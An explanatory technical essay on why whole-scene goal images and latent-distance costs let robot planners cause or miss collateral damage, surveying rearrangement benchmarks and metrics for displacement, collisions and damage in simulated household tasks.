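The obvious reply is to give the robot more sensors. In the formula, an extra sensor $h$ replaces the image $g(x)$ with the pair $(g(x), h(x))$. The pair can differ between states that produce the same image, and it always differs between states that produce different images. A second camera behind the counter would show the crack in the vase, and one pointed at the floor would show the shard.

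But a new sensor changes the score only if the goal includes a reading from it. Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues (2026), in *Visuo-Tactile World Models*, gave a robot hand touch sensors in its fingertips. The same image of the hand around a cup can precede different events depending on whether the fingers are touching the cup, which the sensors can detect. With touch, the model's predictions of how objects move had about a third less error, and planning succeeded up to 35 percent more often. But the goal was still an image, and the score compared only visual latents. The robot could detect by touch that it was squeezing the carton, but the score included no penalty for squeezing it.

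Temperature is easy to add to the goal, at least in principle. The owner could also photograph the goal state with an infrared camera, and the final state would then have to match in temperature too. Hot milk would increase the penalty, but so would a warm kettle, even though its temperature doesn't matter.

Kim and colleagues also tried to do without the infrared camera after training. They trained a model to predict infrared images from colour ones. With that model's filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than with the two-camera filter and at more variable temperatures. The robot had learned that lifting the pan helps, but it still could not detect how hot the wax was. For the rice, they instead made the filter stricter, aiming to let through about 12 percent of the movements that cause spills. With or without touch, the robot then spilled in 14 percent of trials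 with a full bottle. A stricter filter can thus make up for missing information, but it also blocks a lot of harmless work. With an empty bottle, the colour-only robot poured in just 18 percent of trials, compared with 60 percent for the robot with touch.

A good final image can expose errors better than extra sensors can. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated robots whose own checks reported success, to find which data would expose the false reports. In a peg-insertion task, the arm's joint speeds exposed 65 percent of them, and an image of the final scene exposed 94 percent. Bedi warns that even 65 percent is optimistic, because the differences in speed were so small that noise in real sensors would hide them. A final image suits this kind of error because a misplaced peg stays where it is, in plain view.

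A robot that kept its recordings of earlier frames could detect other cases, such as milk that it spilled and then wiped up, or a vase that left the frame in pieces. Of these remedies, only memory could protect an heirloom, because a continuous record can show whether the vase now on the counter is the one that stood there before.

World models are still poor at keeping track of objects that leave the view. *MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten video-generating models on 360 clips in which something changes, the camera turns away while the change continues, and then the camera turns back. No model reliably kept track of the object. *WorldMemBench* (2026) tested nine models and found that remembering static scenery well does not imply following events out of view. Some models also introduce substitutions themselves. *World Observer* (2026) shows objects that vanish, freeze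 or come back as "impostor" versions after leaving the frame. Its method reduces such errors by generating the scene from additional viewpoints at the same time. All three papers concern generated video, so they provide only indirect evidence about planners that work with latents.

A plain recording of past frames would avoid much of this trouble, since it involves no prediction. But it would miss anything outside the camera's view, such as a swap behind the carton. And as with touch, storing the evidence doesn't make the planner use it. A single goal image of the vase on the counter can't specify that it must be the same vase as this morning. Someone would have to think of the vase in advance and add that requirement separately.

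## Telling intended changes from collateral changes in a whole-scene goal image

The owner's photograph at least requires a whole vase on the counter, though any identical vase would do. Visible, lasting damage therefore raises a plan's cost, even if nobody has listed the vase or the carton as something to protect. But this protection is weak, because the cost combines all differences from the photograph, whatever caused them, without distinguishing the ones that matter.

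### Intended, collateral and incidental differences

Sorting these differences requires knowing three states of the scene: the start state, when the robot receives its task; the goal state, shown in the photograph; and the final state, when the robot stops.

- An intended difference lies between start and goal, and the task calls for it. The mug is on the counter and should be on the shelf.
- An incidental difference also lies between start and goal, but the task does not call for it. The sun has moved since the owner took the photograph, the arm is in another pose, or somebody has left a newspaper on the counter.
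- A collateral difference lies between start and final state. The robot caused it, and the task did not call for it. The vase was whole and is now broken.

The terminal cost compares only the final state with the goal:

| Object | Start | Goal | Final state | What the robot did | Adds to the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | on the counter | on the shelf | on the shelf | made the intended change | No |
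| Mug | on the counter | on the shelf | on the counter | failed to make it | Yes |
| Vase | whole | whole | broken | collateral damage | Yes |
| Newspaper | on the counter | absent | on the counter | left it alone, as it should | Yes |
| Newspaper | on the counter | absent | in the bin | threw it away, a collateral change | No |

The cost function favors removing the newspaper, although the owner wants it left where it is. Both the newspaper and the mug are on the counter now, and neither is there in the goal photograph, so the two images alone cannot show that the owner wants the mug moved but not the newspaper.

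A change in lighting usually does less harm. The robot can't change the sunlight, just as it can't mend a broken vase, so the resulting mismatch with the goal image is about the same for every plan and has little effect on which one it chooses. The arm's pose does affect the choice, so the robot will try to copy the pose in the photograph.

### A toppled glass against a misplaced mug

Suppose the encoder divides the picture into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches, and each patch that differs from the goal adds 1 to the cost. The mug fills six patches, and a small upright glass fills two. The search has found two candidate plans.

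Plan A puts the mug exactly in its place but topples the glass. The two patches where the glass stood now show bare counter, and two others show the glass lying on its side, so four patches differ from the goal.

Plan B moves the mug around the glass but runs out of actions before the mug reaches its place. The mug appears in six patches where the photograph has no mug and is missing from the six where it should be, so 12 patches differ.

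The planner picks Plan A. A plan that placed the mug and spared the glass would have a cost of 0 and beat both plans, so the problem arises only when such a plan is too long for the planner's horizon or the search misses it.

In general, an object that fills $a$ patches adds $2a$ to the cost once it has moved clear of its old outline. The penalty for damage therefore depends on the object's area in the image, not its value, so a crystal glass adds as much as a plastic one that fills the same area. If the glass stood at half the distance from the camera, it would fill about four times as many patches, toppling it would add 16 to the cost, and Plan B would have the lower total. The penalty also doesn't depend on how far an object has moved once it is clear of its old outline. A mug adds 12 whether it is just beside the shelf or at the far end of the counter.

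### What latent distances weigh

Real latents differ by degrees rather than by a whole number of patches. If an encoder mixes information between patches, a toppled glass can also change the numbers for the bare counter next to it, so the glass might count for more than four patches. It might also count for much less if the encoder barely represents glasses.

Several papers from 2026 measured what latent distances respond to. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked pairs of frames from recorded robot runs by latent distance and by how much the task's own variables differed, such as the position of a block, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On a cube-moving task, the correlation was 0.00 for LeWM and 0.46 for DINO-WM. On pushing a T-shaped block, it was 0.13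 for LeWM and 0.70 for DINO-WM.

Yet simple regression models accurately recovered most of these variables from the latents of both systems. LeWM's latent contains the cube's position, but that position barely affects the distance the planner uses.

The reason is that the latents vary more along some directions than others. If they have variance $\lambda_j$ along direction $j$, that direction contributes $2\lambda_j$ on average to the squared distance between two randomly chosen scenes. Suppose one number in the latent reflects whether the glass is standing and another reflects the arm's position. If the number for the glass has a tenth of the standard deviation of the number for the arm, it contributes a hundredth as much to the squared distance on average. Hu, Zheng and colleagues prove that a latent can allow exact recovery of the scene's state while the correlation between the two kinds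 of distance is arbitrarily close to zero.

Latent distance is also a weak measure of how far something has moved. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured it for LeWM in a simulated world of two rooms. The average latent distance was 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart, 20.6 for positions 80 to 100 units apart, and 19.9 for positions more than 150 units apart. In this one toy environment, latent distance levels off much as the patch count does.

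Hu, Zheng and colleagues trained LeWM's encoder so that latent distances would follow differences in variables they had selected for each task, and success at moving the cube rose from 64 to 71 percent. This kind of training helps with the mug, but it would help with the glass only if someone included the glass in the selected variables.

### When the photograph is out of date

A goal image can also cause damage by leading a robot to undo other people's changes. Suppose the owner took the photograph on Monday, and on Wednesday somebody leaves a newspaper that fills 20 patches. The final scene differs from the photograph in 20 patches if the robot moves the mug and leaves the newspaper alone, but in only 12 if it removes the newspaper and never touches the mug. A planner that minimizes the patch count and can do only one of the two jobs would remove the newspaper.

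The robot may even undo a precaution. If somebody has moved the vase back from the edge of the counter since Monday, the photograph still shows it near the edge, and pushing it there lowers the cost. If somebody has put the milk in the fridge, a more capable robot would have a reason to take it out again. (Impact penalties can lead to the same kind of meddling, known as interference, when the designer chooses the baseline badly.)

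Even a planner that looks only one action ahead can go wrong this way, because an arm sweep that knocks the newspaper off the counter scores better than one that misses it.

Changing the penalty for every mismatch reduces one error but increases the other. A higher penalty protects the glass but gives the robot more incentive to remove the newspaper, and a lower penalty does the reverse.

### Visual room rearrangement

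Researchers have a well-developed test in which the goal is a whole scene. In *Rearrangement*, Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) proposed it as a standard task for robots and simulated agents, which must bring a physical environment into a specified state. The goal can be given as an image, a description, or a set of coordinates, or by letting the agent look around the room beforehand, in which case the instruction amounts to "make it like it was before". They warn that an image can fail to specify the goal fully, for instance when it does not show some of the objects.

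Batra and colleagues also say that an agent does not succeed if it puts the right objects in place but makes a mess of everything else. In their scheme, an agent scores above zero only if it also passes a "do no harm" test defined by the task designer. A simple version checks that nothing outside the task has moved, and a finer one could limit the force on any object. They take no position on the states a solution passes through.

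Weihs, Deitke and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Room Rearrangement*, turned this idea into a benchmark of 6,000 tasks in 120 simulated rooms. It works in two stages:

1. In the walkthrough, the agent explores the room in its goal state for up to 250 actions and records what it sees.
2. The experimenters take the agent out and change one to five objects, by moving them or by opening or closing things such as drawers.
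3. In the unshuffle stage, the agent returns and has to restore the room.

An object counts as restored if the box around it overlaps the box at its goal position by at least half, measured as shared volume divided by combined volume. A door or drawer has to be within 0.2 of its goal openness, on a scale from 0 to 1. A broken object never counts as restored.

Success is 1 if every object in the room ends in place and 0 otherwise. A second metric, Fixed Strict, gives partial credit. Let $M_{\text{start}}$ be the set of objects out of place at the start of the unshuffle stage and $M_{\text{end}}$ the set out of place at the end. Then

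$$\text{Fixed Strict} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } M_{\text{end}} \text{ contains an object that is not in } M_{\text{start}}, \\ 1 - \dfrac{|M_{\text{end}}|}{|M_{\text{start}}|} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that restores two of three misplaced objects and leaves the rest of the room as it was scores 67 percent. If it also knocks a plate out of place, it scores 0. Later papers add a metric called Misplaced, which is the number of objects out of place at the end divided by the number out of place at the start. It exceeds 1 if the agent leaves more objects out of place than it found.

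Unlike the patch count with the glass, Fixed Strict gives the plate priority over the task. But like other comparisons of start and end, it does not detect when the agent knocks over a plate and sets it upright again. The overlap test ignores orientation, so a bowl that ends upside down in its usual spot can pass. If the agent breaks one of the objects it was supposed to restore, it loses credit for that object but keeps credit for the others.

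These metrics also don't distinguish between the two plans for the mug. Plan A knocks over the glass and leaves it out of place, while Plan B only fails to put the mug in place. Both plans get 0 for Success, 0 for Fixed Strict and 1 for Misplaced.

### Results

The best learned agent that Weihs and colleagues tested restored the whole room in 0.3 percent of test tasks. A hand-written program with full information about the room did so in 83 percent.

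Later methods build an explicit model of the room and look for differences. In *SplatR* (Arjun, Melnik and Nandi, 2024), the agent builds a three-dimensional model during the walkthrough, from which it can render the goal state from any viewpoint. In the unshuffle stage, it uses DINOv2, the encoder that DINO-WM also uses, to compare each camera image patch by patch with the goal state rendered from the same viewpoint.

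*Trial-Oriented Visual Rearrangement* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) represents the room as a cloud of points in space. Its agent tries an action, counts the points that still differ from the goal, and treats the action as effective if the count has dropped by more than a threshold of 50.

| Method | Source | Test tasks | Success | Fixed Strict | Misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best two-stage learned agent | Weihs and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.4% | not reported |
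| SplatR | Arjun and colleagues | 26 | 3.9% | 36.3% | 0.62 |
| Trial-oriented agent | Liu, Song and colleagues | 1,000 | 18.5% | 40.6% | 0.63 |

A newer method, from *Rethinking Visual Rearrangement from A Diffusion Perspective* (Qi, Song and colleagues, 2026), treats the shuffling of a room like the spreading of molecules and learns to reverse it. According to the website PaperNotes, its success rate is 17.8 percent, up from 14.2 percent.

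Success is low mainly because agents don't restore all the changed objects. Liu, Song and colleagues report that their agent fails most often because it does not detect all the changes. It is harder to tell how much credit agents lose by disturbing other things. Arjun and colleagues also report the share of objects restored when the strict rule is not applied, which is 38.9 percent, 2.6 points above Fixed Strict. They read the small gap as a sign that the agent rarely moves the wrong object. But there are only 26 tasks, so the gap could come from a single one in which the agent restored two of three objects and displaced a fourth.

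The point count of Liu, Song and colleagues has the same weakness as the patch count. In an invented example, putting a large box back removes 400 differing points, and knocking over an eggcup on the way adds 60. The net drop is 340, well above the threshold, so the agent records a successful action.

The benchmark in *Embodied Scene Rearrangement Planning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using a goal photograph. The agent gets one picture of a furnished room from above and has to move up to six pieces of furniture to match it. A planner with complete information about the room succeeded in 30 percent of tasks, while agents that worked from camera images succeeded in 18 to 20 percent. Every method scored 0 on tasks with four or more pieces to move.

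With two or three pieces of furniture, the agents that worked from images left them, on average, between 4 and 12 percent farther from their proper places than they had found them. These figures may not hold for the best current models, since one of the agents ran on a small general-purpose vision-language model, and switching to a stronger one raised the agent's overall success rate from 18 to 23 percent. The benchmark can't show broken lamps, because the simulator blocks any movement that would cause a collision.

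Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that a picture from above states a goal unambiguously because it shows which objects to move and where to put them. That is true in their benchmark, where they made each starting room by displacing furniture from the goal layout, so every difference between the two is intended. The same holds for the 6,000 tasks of Weihs and colleagues. Both benchmarks can show whether an agent disturbs objects that were already in place, but neither includes an object, such as a newspaper, that differs from the goal image and should still be left alone.

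Liu, Song and colleagues go further in the other direction with a second set of 9,000 tasks. In 1,500 of them, a new object has appeared in the room since the walkthrough, and the agent has to find it and throw it out. This rule is right for their example, empty bottles that visitors left behind, but would be wrong for a visitor's reading glasses.

### Masks

One remedy is a mask, a map that marks which patches of the picture count. The owner could mark the mug's old place on the counter and its new place on the shelf. Changes to the newspaper would then no longer count, which solves the problem of the outdated photograph, but neither would changes to the glass. Plan A's penalty would fall from 4 to 0, and the mask would remove the one protection that the whole-scene picture offered.

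The owner could instead give fragile things extra weight. If the two patches where the glass stands count $w$ each, Plan A's total is $2w + 2$ and Plan B's is still 12, so Plan B has the lower total once $w$ is greater than 5. This protects the glass but not anything the owner forgets to mark, so the owner must again list every object that could break.

A computer could learn the weights from recordings. *SWIM* (Hu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) does this for the variables that describe a simulated scene. It trains a network to infer which action a robot took from the changes that followed, with an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 on each variable's change. A penalty pushes all the weights down, so a variable keeps a high weight only if its changes help identify the action. The weights then guide the training of the encoder. On five tasks, planning success was 1 to 6 percentage points higher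 than with equal weights.

In the single-cube task, five of the scene's 22 variables kept a weight of at least 0.5 at the default setting. Four describe the arm, and the fifth is the cube's height. When Hu, Bo and colleagues added 26 variables from unrelated recordings, none received a weight above 0.31.

That result is useful for finding what a robot acts on, but counterproductive for protecting the things it should leave alone. If the people who made the recordings were always careful to avoid the vase, its state never changed and so explains none of their actions. The method would therefore probably give the vase a low weight.

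### Comparing the start with the goal

The robot could also work out what the task is by comparing the start with the goal. It would change whatever differs between the two and leave the rest as it is, so nobody would have to mention the glass.

This rule fails on the example above when it is applied patch by patch. Suppose each wrong patch counts $w$ if it should have stayed the same and 1 if it should have changed. The four patches that Plan A spoils all belong to the counter, which should have stayed the same, so Plan A's total is $4w$. Plan B leaves six patches on the shelf without their mug, at 1 each, and its mug covers six patches that should have stayed the same, at $w$ each, for a total of $6 + 6w$. Plan A therefore has the lower total for every $w$.

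The comparison has to be made object by object. The mug is part of the task because its position differs between the start and goal images, while the glass is a bystander because it is in the same place in both. A planner that rejected every plan in which a bystander ends out of place would then reject Plan A. This applies the logic of Fixed Strict and the "do no harm" test to choosing a plan rather than scoring a finished run. The planner would need to identify objects reliably and match them between images. SplatR's patch comparison often reported false changes on plain walls and mirrors because of flaws in the generated images, and Arjun and colleagues note that its patches may be too coarse for objects as small as a pencil.

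Even with perfect recognition, comparing the start with the goal image fails when the goal photograph is out of date. If a newspaper differs between the two, for example, the comparison counts that difference as part of the task.

Batra and colleagues suggest showing an agent scenes that are not the goal, so that it can tell important features from unimportant ones. For example, the owner of the mug could take two photographs in one session, one before moving the mug to the shelf and one after, so that only the mug differs between them. If the robot finds other differences between the goal photograph and the scene on Wednesday, they arose after the session, and it can leave them as they are. This method fails when the owner wants the later changes undone, as in a request to make the counter look the way it did on Monday.

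Another way to avoid stale differences is to edit a current picture. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe users who scan a room with a phone, drag the sofa to a new spot on the screen and let software draw the result. This goal image matches the current room except for the sofa, though flaws in the drawing can add other differences. It goes out of date as soon as someone else puts something down in the room.

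An agent might use common sense, without a second picture, to tell whether the mug or the newspaper in a goal image is the intended change. *Housekeep* (2022) tests agents that tidy simulated homes by reasoning about where things belong, and one of its metrics is the share of human reviewers who agree that an object is in the right place. Such an agent could guess that a newspaper on a kitchen counter is normal and a sock is not. It will go wrong where a household differs from most, for example when somebody has left the sock there as a reminder to mend it.

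### Asking the owner

Before it starts, the robot could list the differences between the counter and the photograph and ask the owner which ones to remove. One question would establish what to do about the newspaper, which comparing images cannot do because the answer depends on what the owner wants.

Asking the owner which changes are intended works only for differences the robot detects. If the robot also asks about every reflection and shadow, the owner will soon say yes to everything. The owner may also be out, or may not know the answer, such as who a newspaper belongs to.

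The glass is a harder case, because nothing has happened to it when the robot asks. It is the same on the counter as in the photograph, so it is not on the list. To ask about the glass, the robot would have to predict that Plan A will knock it over and single this out, among all the changes it predicts, as one the owner might mind.

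## Measuring what robots disturb while completing tasks

A success rate doesn't show whether a robot would disturb a nearby glass while completing its task, so researchers have to measure disturbances separately. Most of these measurements come from simulation, where the software stores the position of every object and the force of every contact. Researchers still have to decide which movements and contacts count as disturbances, and every definition misses some.

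### Displacement, force, damage and video

Write $p_i(t)$ for the position of a bystander object $i$ at step $t$ of a run that lasts $T$ steps. Its net displacement compares the end with the start, and its peak displacement is the farthest it ever gets from where it started:

$$\text{net}_i = \lVert p_i(T) - p_i(0) \rVert, \qquad \text{peak}_i = \max_{t} \lVert p_i(t) - p_i(0) \rVert.$$

If a robot pushes a vase 30 centimetres to the edge of the counter and then back, the net displacement is zero, the peak displacement is 30 centimetres, and the total distance moved is 60 centimetres.

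None of these figures changes when the gripper crushes the milk carton without moving it. Contact force would register the crushing, but it doesn't measure heat or spilled liquid, and a push that leaves an iron pan unharmed can break a wine glass. A damage model calculates harm from force, heat and liquid, with separate limits for each object. It doesn't count unwelcome changes that cause no damage, such as moving the newspaper to the bin. Finally, a model that reads images can judge from video frames whether the robot hit anything. This doesn't require a simulator, but it only covers what the frames show.

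| What the robot does | Net displacement | Peak displacement | High contact force | Damage model | Video judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gently pushes the vase to the edge and back | No | Yes | No | No | If a frame shows it |
| Crushes the carton without moving it | No | No | Yes | Yes | If the dent is visible |
| Pours water on a laptop | No | No | No | Yes | If the water is visible |
| Drops the newspaper in the bin | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

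*BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) is an early benchmark that measures disruption as well as task success. It has 100 simulated household activities, such as packing lunches, and scores success by the share of goal conditions that hold. Two secondary metrics measure disruption. Kinematic disarrangement is the displacement the agent causes. Logical disarrangement is how much the statements describing the scene change, such as whether something is soaked or stained, so it can register a spill that moves no object. Users can compute both metrics between two moments, such as the start and the end, or add up the changes over time.

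Both metrics include the changes that the task requires, such as moving the apple to pack a lunch. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recorded 500 demonstrations by people in virtual reality, and users can express a robot's figure relative to a person's. A robot that displaces twice as much as a person doing the same task has probably moved things it could have left alone. But the benchmark treats disarrangement as a measure of efficiency, along with time taken and distance travelled, and it doesn't affect the success score. Disarrangement also mattered little at the time, because a standard learning algorithm, trained on the 12 simplest activities with realistic movements and sensors, met none of their goal conditions.

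### How far an obstacle may move

In LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms, objects rarely get in the arm's way. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced SafeLIBERO, which adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. Each task has two versions, one with obstacles near the target and one with obstacles directly in the arm's path. Each of the 32 scenes has 50 random arrangements, so a full test takes 1,600 runs. A collision does not end the run, so the robot can hit an obstacle and still complete the task.

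Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, spells out what SafeLIBERO's code counts as a collision. If the obstacle has shifted by $\Delta x$, $\Delta y$ and $\Delta z$ along the three axes, the run is a collision when, at any step,

$$|\Delta x| + |\Delta y| + |\Delta z| > 1 \text{ mm}.$$

An obstacle that shifts 0.4 millimetres along each axis therefore counts, although it has moved only 0.7 millimetres in a straight line. The rule applies to only one designated obstacle per scene, so a robot that knocks over something else can still be recorded as having disturbed nothing.

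Agarwal ran the vision-language-action model $\pi_{0.5}$ through the whole benchmark. It completed the task in 60 percent of runs and disturbed the obstacle in 83 percent. Only 15 percent of runs were safe completions, in which it finished the task without any recorded disturbance, so three quarters of its successful runs involved a disturbance.

One millimetre is a strict limit, since a robot that only brushes against a bottle does little harm. Agarwal replayed the recorded movements and rescored them with a limit of 10 millimetres. The result barely changes for the unmodified robot. Its median displacement of the obstacle was about 15 centimetres, and more than nine in ten of its disturbances exceeded the new limit. At least 75 percent of all its runs would still count as collisions.

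The limit matters somewhat more for robots designed to avoid collisions. Agarwal also tested shields, which check each movement and alter it if it would bring the arm too close to the obstacle. The collision rate was 31.3 percent with a shield around the hand alone and 25.2 percent with one that also covered the wrist and forearm. With the limit at 10 millimetres, the wider shield's advantage shrank from 6.1 to 5.1 percentage points. The disturbances that remained with the wider shield were also smaller, with a median of about 3 centimetres.

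Collision rates need to be reported with success rates, because a robot can avoid collisions by never moving. With the wider shield, the robot avoided the obstacle but failed at the task in 22 percent of runs, compared with 1.5 percent without a shield.

Measuring displacement and measuring contact can also give different results for the same runs. In a second benchmark, Agarwal used six conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle, and measured how far the obstacle was from where it should have been at that moment. By this measure, the complete system, a wide shield that also tracks the obstacle, cut the collision rate from 66 to 27 percent. The share of runs in which the robot itself touched the obstacle fell from 54 to 13 percent, so fewer than half of the remaining disturbances involved such a touch. An arm can, for example, push an obstacle with the object it is carrying, which a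 record of the arm's own contacts would miss.

*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) criticises benchmarks that treat a 2-millimetre nudge of a cup the same as a sweep that knocks it off the table. Its own benchmark has 80 tasks for a two-armed robot in four furnished rooms. It counts a collision when any object other than the target moves more than 1 centimetre or turns more than 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees), or when the robot presses on fixed furniture with a sustained force of more than 10 newtons (about the weight of one kilogram). These limits avoid penalising light touches, but the paper's criticism still applies to larger disturbances, because a run is marked only as a collision whether a cup slides 2 centimetres or falls to the floor.

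| Test | Robot model | Collisions | Success | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLIBERO, no shield | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 83% | 60% | 15% |
| SafeLIBERO, Agarwal's complete system | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 27% | 60% | 52% |
| RoboPRO, no added obstacles | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 12% | 70% | 66% |
| RoboPRO, cluttered | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 32% | 61% | 48% |
| RoboPRO, cluttered | $\pi_0$ | 45% | 47% | 33% |
| RoboPRO, cluttered | X-VLA | 39% | 40% | 28% |

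The cluttered scenes contain 6 to 15 obstacles, placed where the arm normally passes when it completes the task. Six were enough to cause most of the problems, and adding more made little difference.

Without a shield, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached 48 percent safe completion in RoboPRO's clutter and 15 percent in SafeLIBERO. The different limits explain little of this gap, because most of the SafeLIBERO disturbances also exceed 10 millimetres. Training probably explains more, because the SafeLIBERO model was trained on the original LIBERO tasks, where the arm rarely has to avoid anything, while half of the demonstrations that Li and colleagues used show an arm moving through clutter without collisions. On a sample of 12 tasks, a version they trained only on uncluttered scenes reached 16 percent safe completion in clutter, compared with 34 percent for the version trained on both kinds of scene. These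 robots seem to avoid obstacles largely because they were trained on demonstrations of avoiding them.

The safe-completion score does not measure damage in failed runs, so a robot that fails and leaves the room tidy scores the same as one that fails and damages it. Li and colleagues compared tasks that need a single skill with tasks that chain two to four, such as opening a cabinet, taking something out and closing it again. The collision rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ was 19 percent on the single-skill tasks and 32 percent on the chained ones. The increase came from failed runs with a collision, which rose from 10 to 23 percent of runs, while successful runs with a collision stayed at 9 percent.

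### OopsieVerse and its health points

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, measure damage instead of movement. Their software works with two existing robot simulators and gives every tracked object, including the robot, a health value that starts at 100 and can only fall. An object consists of one or more rigid parts, called links, and its health is that of its worst link. At each step, the software subtracts the damage from three sources:

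$$h(t) = h(t-1) - d_{\text{mech}}(t) - d_{\text{therm}}(t) - d_{\text{fluid}}(t).$$

For mechanical damage, the software splits each contact force on a link into a part along the direction in which the link is accelerating and a part at right angles to it. Adding up the sizes of these parts over all contacts gives $F_\parallel$, which is large in knocks and drops, and $F_\perp$, which is large when something squeezes the link or presses on it. The damage is

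$$d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda \max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - \mathcal{E},\, 0).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the load that the link withstands, $\Lambda$ is the rate at which damage builds up beyond it, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights given to impact and squeezing. A paper cup survives a fall better than a tight grip, so its $\beta$ should be high. As an invented example, suppose a glass has $\alpha = \beta = 1$, withstands 20 newtons, and loses 2 points per step for each newton beyond that. A load of 35 newtons removes 30 points per step and destroys the glass in four steps, while a load of 19 newtons does no damage however long it lasts.

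Heat and liquid work the same way. An object loses health in proportion to how far its temperature $T$ lies outside its safe range, so above the upper limit

$$d_{\text{therm}} = \Lambda_{\text{hot}}\,(T - T_{\text{hot}}),$$

with a matching formula for cold. For liquid, the software counts the simulated droplets $c$ that touch a link and subtracts the number $C$ that it tolerates:

$$d_{\text{fluid}} = \Lambda_{\text{fluid}} \max(c - C,\, 0).$$

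Only one of the two simulators models temperature and liquids, so the other version covers mechanical damage alone.

Because health never recovers, it records much of what a final picture leaves out. A laptop that the robot soaks and then dries stays damaged. Each simulated object also has its own health, so putting an identical vase on the counter does not restore the broken one. But the robot could carry the vase into another room without lowering its health. Somebody also has to set the limits for each object, so a damage model still depends on a list of what is fragile. Balaji and colleagues expect that language models could fill in many of these values, and they describe their formulas as approximations of the real physics.

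The benchmark has 32 tasks, built from 21 designs, with 17 tasks in one simulator and 15 in the other. Most can be done in an easy way that risks damage or a more careful way that avoids it. Examples include putting a cereal box on a shelf next to bottles and a wine glass, pouring water beside a laptop, picking up an egg, and adding a log to a lit fireplace.

Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model, without further training. They counted a completion as safe if no damage event occurred, and they measured average health over each entire run, including failed runs.

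| Task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41 |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% | 0.2 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Pick up a scrubber | 28% | 8% | 85 |
| Move food from the counter to a microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% | 71 |

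Across the eight tasks, GR00T finished 60 percent of the time on average and finished safely 11 percent of the time. Average health is worth reporting because it also reflects damage done in failed runs. When GR00T moved food, every success was safe, but average health was only 29, so the failed runs must have done a great deal of damage.

Not all of these figures describe side effects on objects unrelated to the task. For opening doors, Balaji and colleagues anticipate strain on the door or the robot's own arm, and for igniting wood, they anticipate heat damage to the robot. A household robot that wrenches a microwave door open is doing its job badly, but the door is part of the task, unlike the mug and the vase.

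The cereal box task is closer to the vase example. It was one of five tasks that people performed by steering a simulated robot remotely to produce training data, half the time with health bars on the screen. Balaji and colleagues then trained robots to imitate the recordings and ran each one 30 times per task. For these runs, they counted a run as safe if every object's health stayed above 95 points, which allows a little damage. A robot trained on all the recordings wiped a counter successfully every time but safely only 35 percent of the time. Training only on the recordings made with health bars, or removing recordings in which any object dropped below 95, substantially raised the rate of safe completion across the five tasks.

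They also used the measured damage as a penalty in reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step, the reward was the task reward minus a weight times the total damage. The robot appeared to learn to avoid much of the damage, as safe completion rose from 13 to 33 percent when shelving the cereal box and from 20 to 100 percent when moving a cup of water. For placing a plate, which the robot learned from scratch, safe completion rose from almost zero to more than 80 percent.

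Some of the improvement carried over to a real arm. One robot had learned from recordings made without health bars and the other from the filtered set, and each attempted the cereal box task and the water task ten times. Observers recorded unsafe behaviour, meaning toppled fragile objects or water on the laptop, in 75 percent of the first robot's trials and 15 percent of the second's. The robots completed the tasks about equally often, in 70 and 75 percent of trials. With 20 trials per robot, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference in unsafe behaviour is large. Both robots received the objects' positions directly, so the test doesn't show whether a robot that works from camera images would do as well.

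### Hazards placed in the robot's way

Random obstacles show how a robot behaves in ordinary clutter, whereas Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, deliberately look for cases where something goes wrong. They record where the simulated robot's hand moves and grasps in a harmless scene, then put a hazardous or fragile object there and run the task again. If nothing goes wrong, they shift the object towards the hand's path and repeat, for up to ten rounds, keeping the task possible throughout.

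Unlike a single threshold, their definitions of harm distinguish violations by how they unfold over time. Some happen in a single moment, such as a collision. Others require an event to occur more than a set number of times, such as repeated blows to the same object. In the rest, one event is dangerous only after another, as when a robot wets its gripper and then touches a socket. The search produced violations of these types in more than 95, 89 and 66 percent of runs, respectively, averaged over six models.

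The average for each model ranged from 65 to 95.5 percent. The search tailors the scene to the robot, so these are not accident rates. But even before the search adjusted anything, the initial placement led to a violation in 39 to 57 percent of runs, depending on the model. In a small test on real robot arms, with a knife on the target object and cups along the path, the robots grasped the knife or knocked over cups in more than 80 percent of trials.

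More capable models had higher violation rates. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97 percent of tasks in harmless scenes, compared with 77 percent for its predecessor OpenVLA, but its violation rate was 90.5 percent, compared with 65 percent for OpenVLA. In RoboPRO, by contrast, the most successful model also had the fewest collisions in clutter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that following instructions well may make unsafe behaviour easier to trigger. A simpler explanation that would fit both results is that a reliable robot takes a predictable path, so it hits an object placed on that path nearly every time but usually misses one placed at random.

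### A model that judges the video

Outside a simulator, nobody has an exact record of positions and forces. In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to replace that record with the judgment of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text. They gave it eight frames from each simulated run and asked whether the robot had touched anything other than the object it was supposed to handle. They told it to compare the first and last frames, then check the middle frames for brief contacts.

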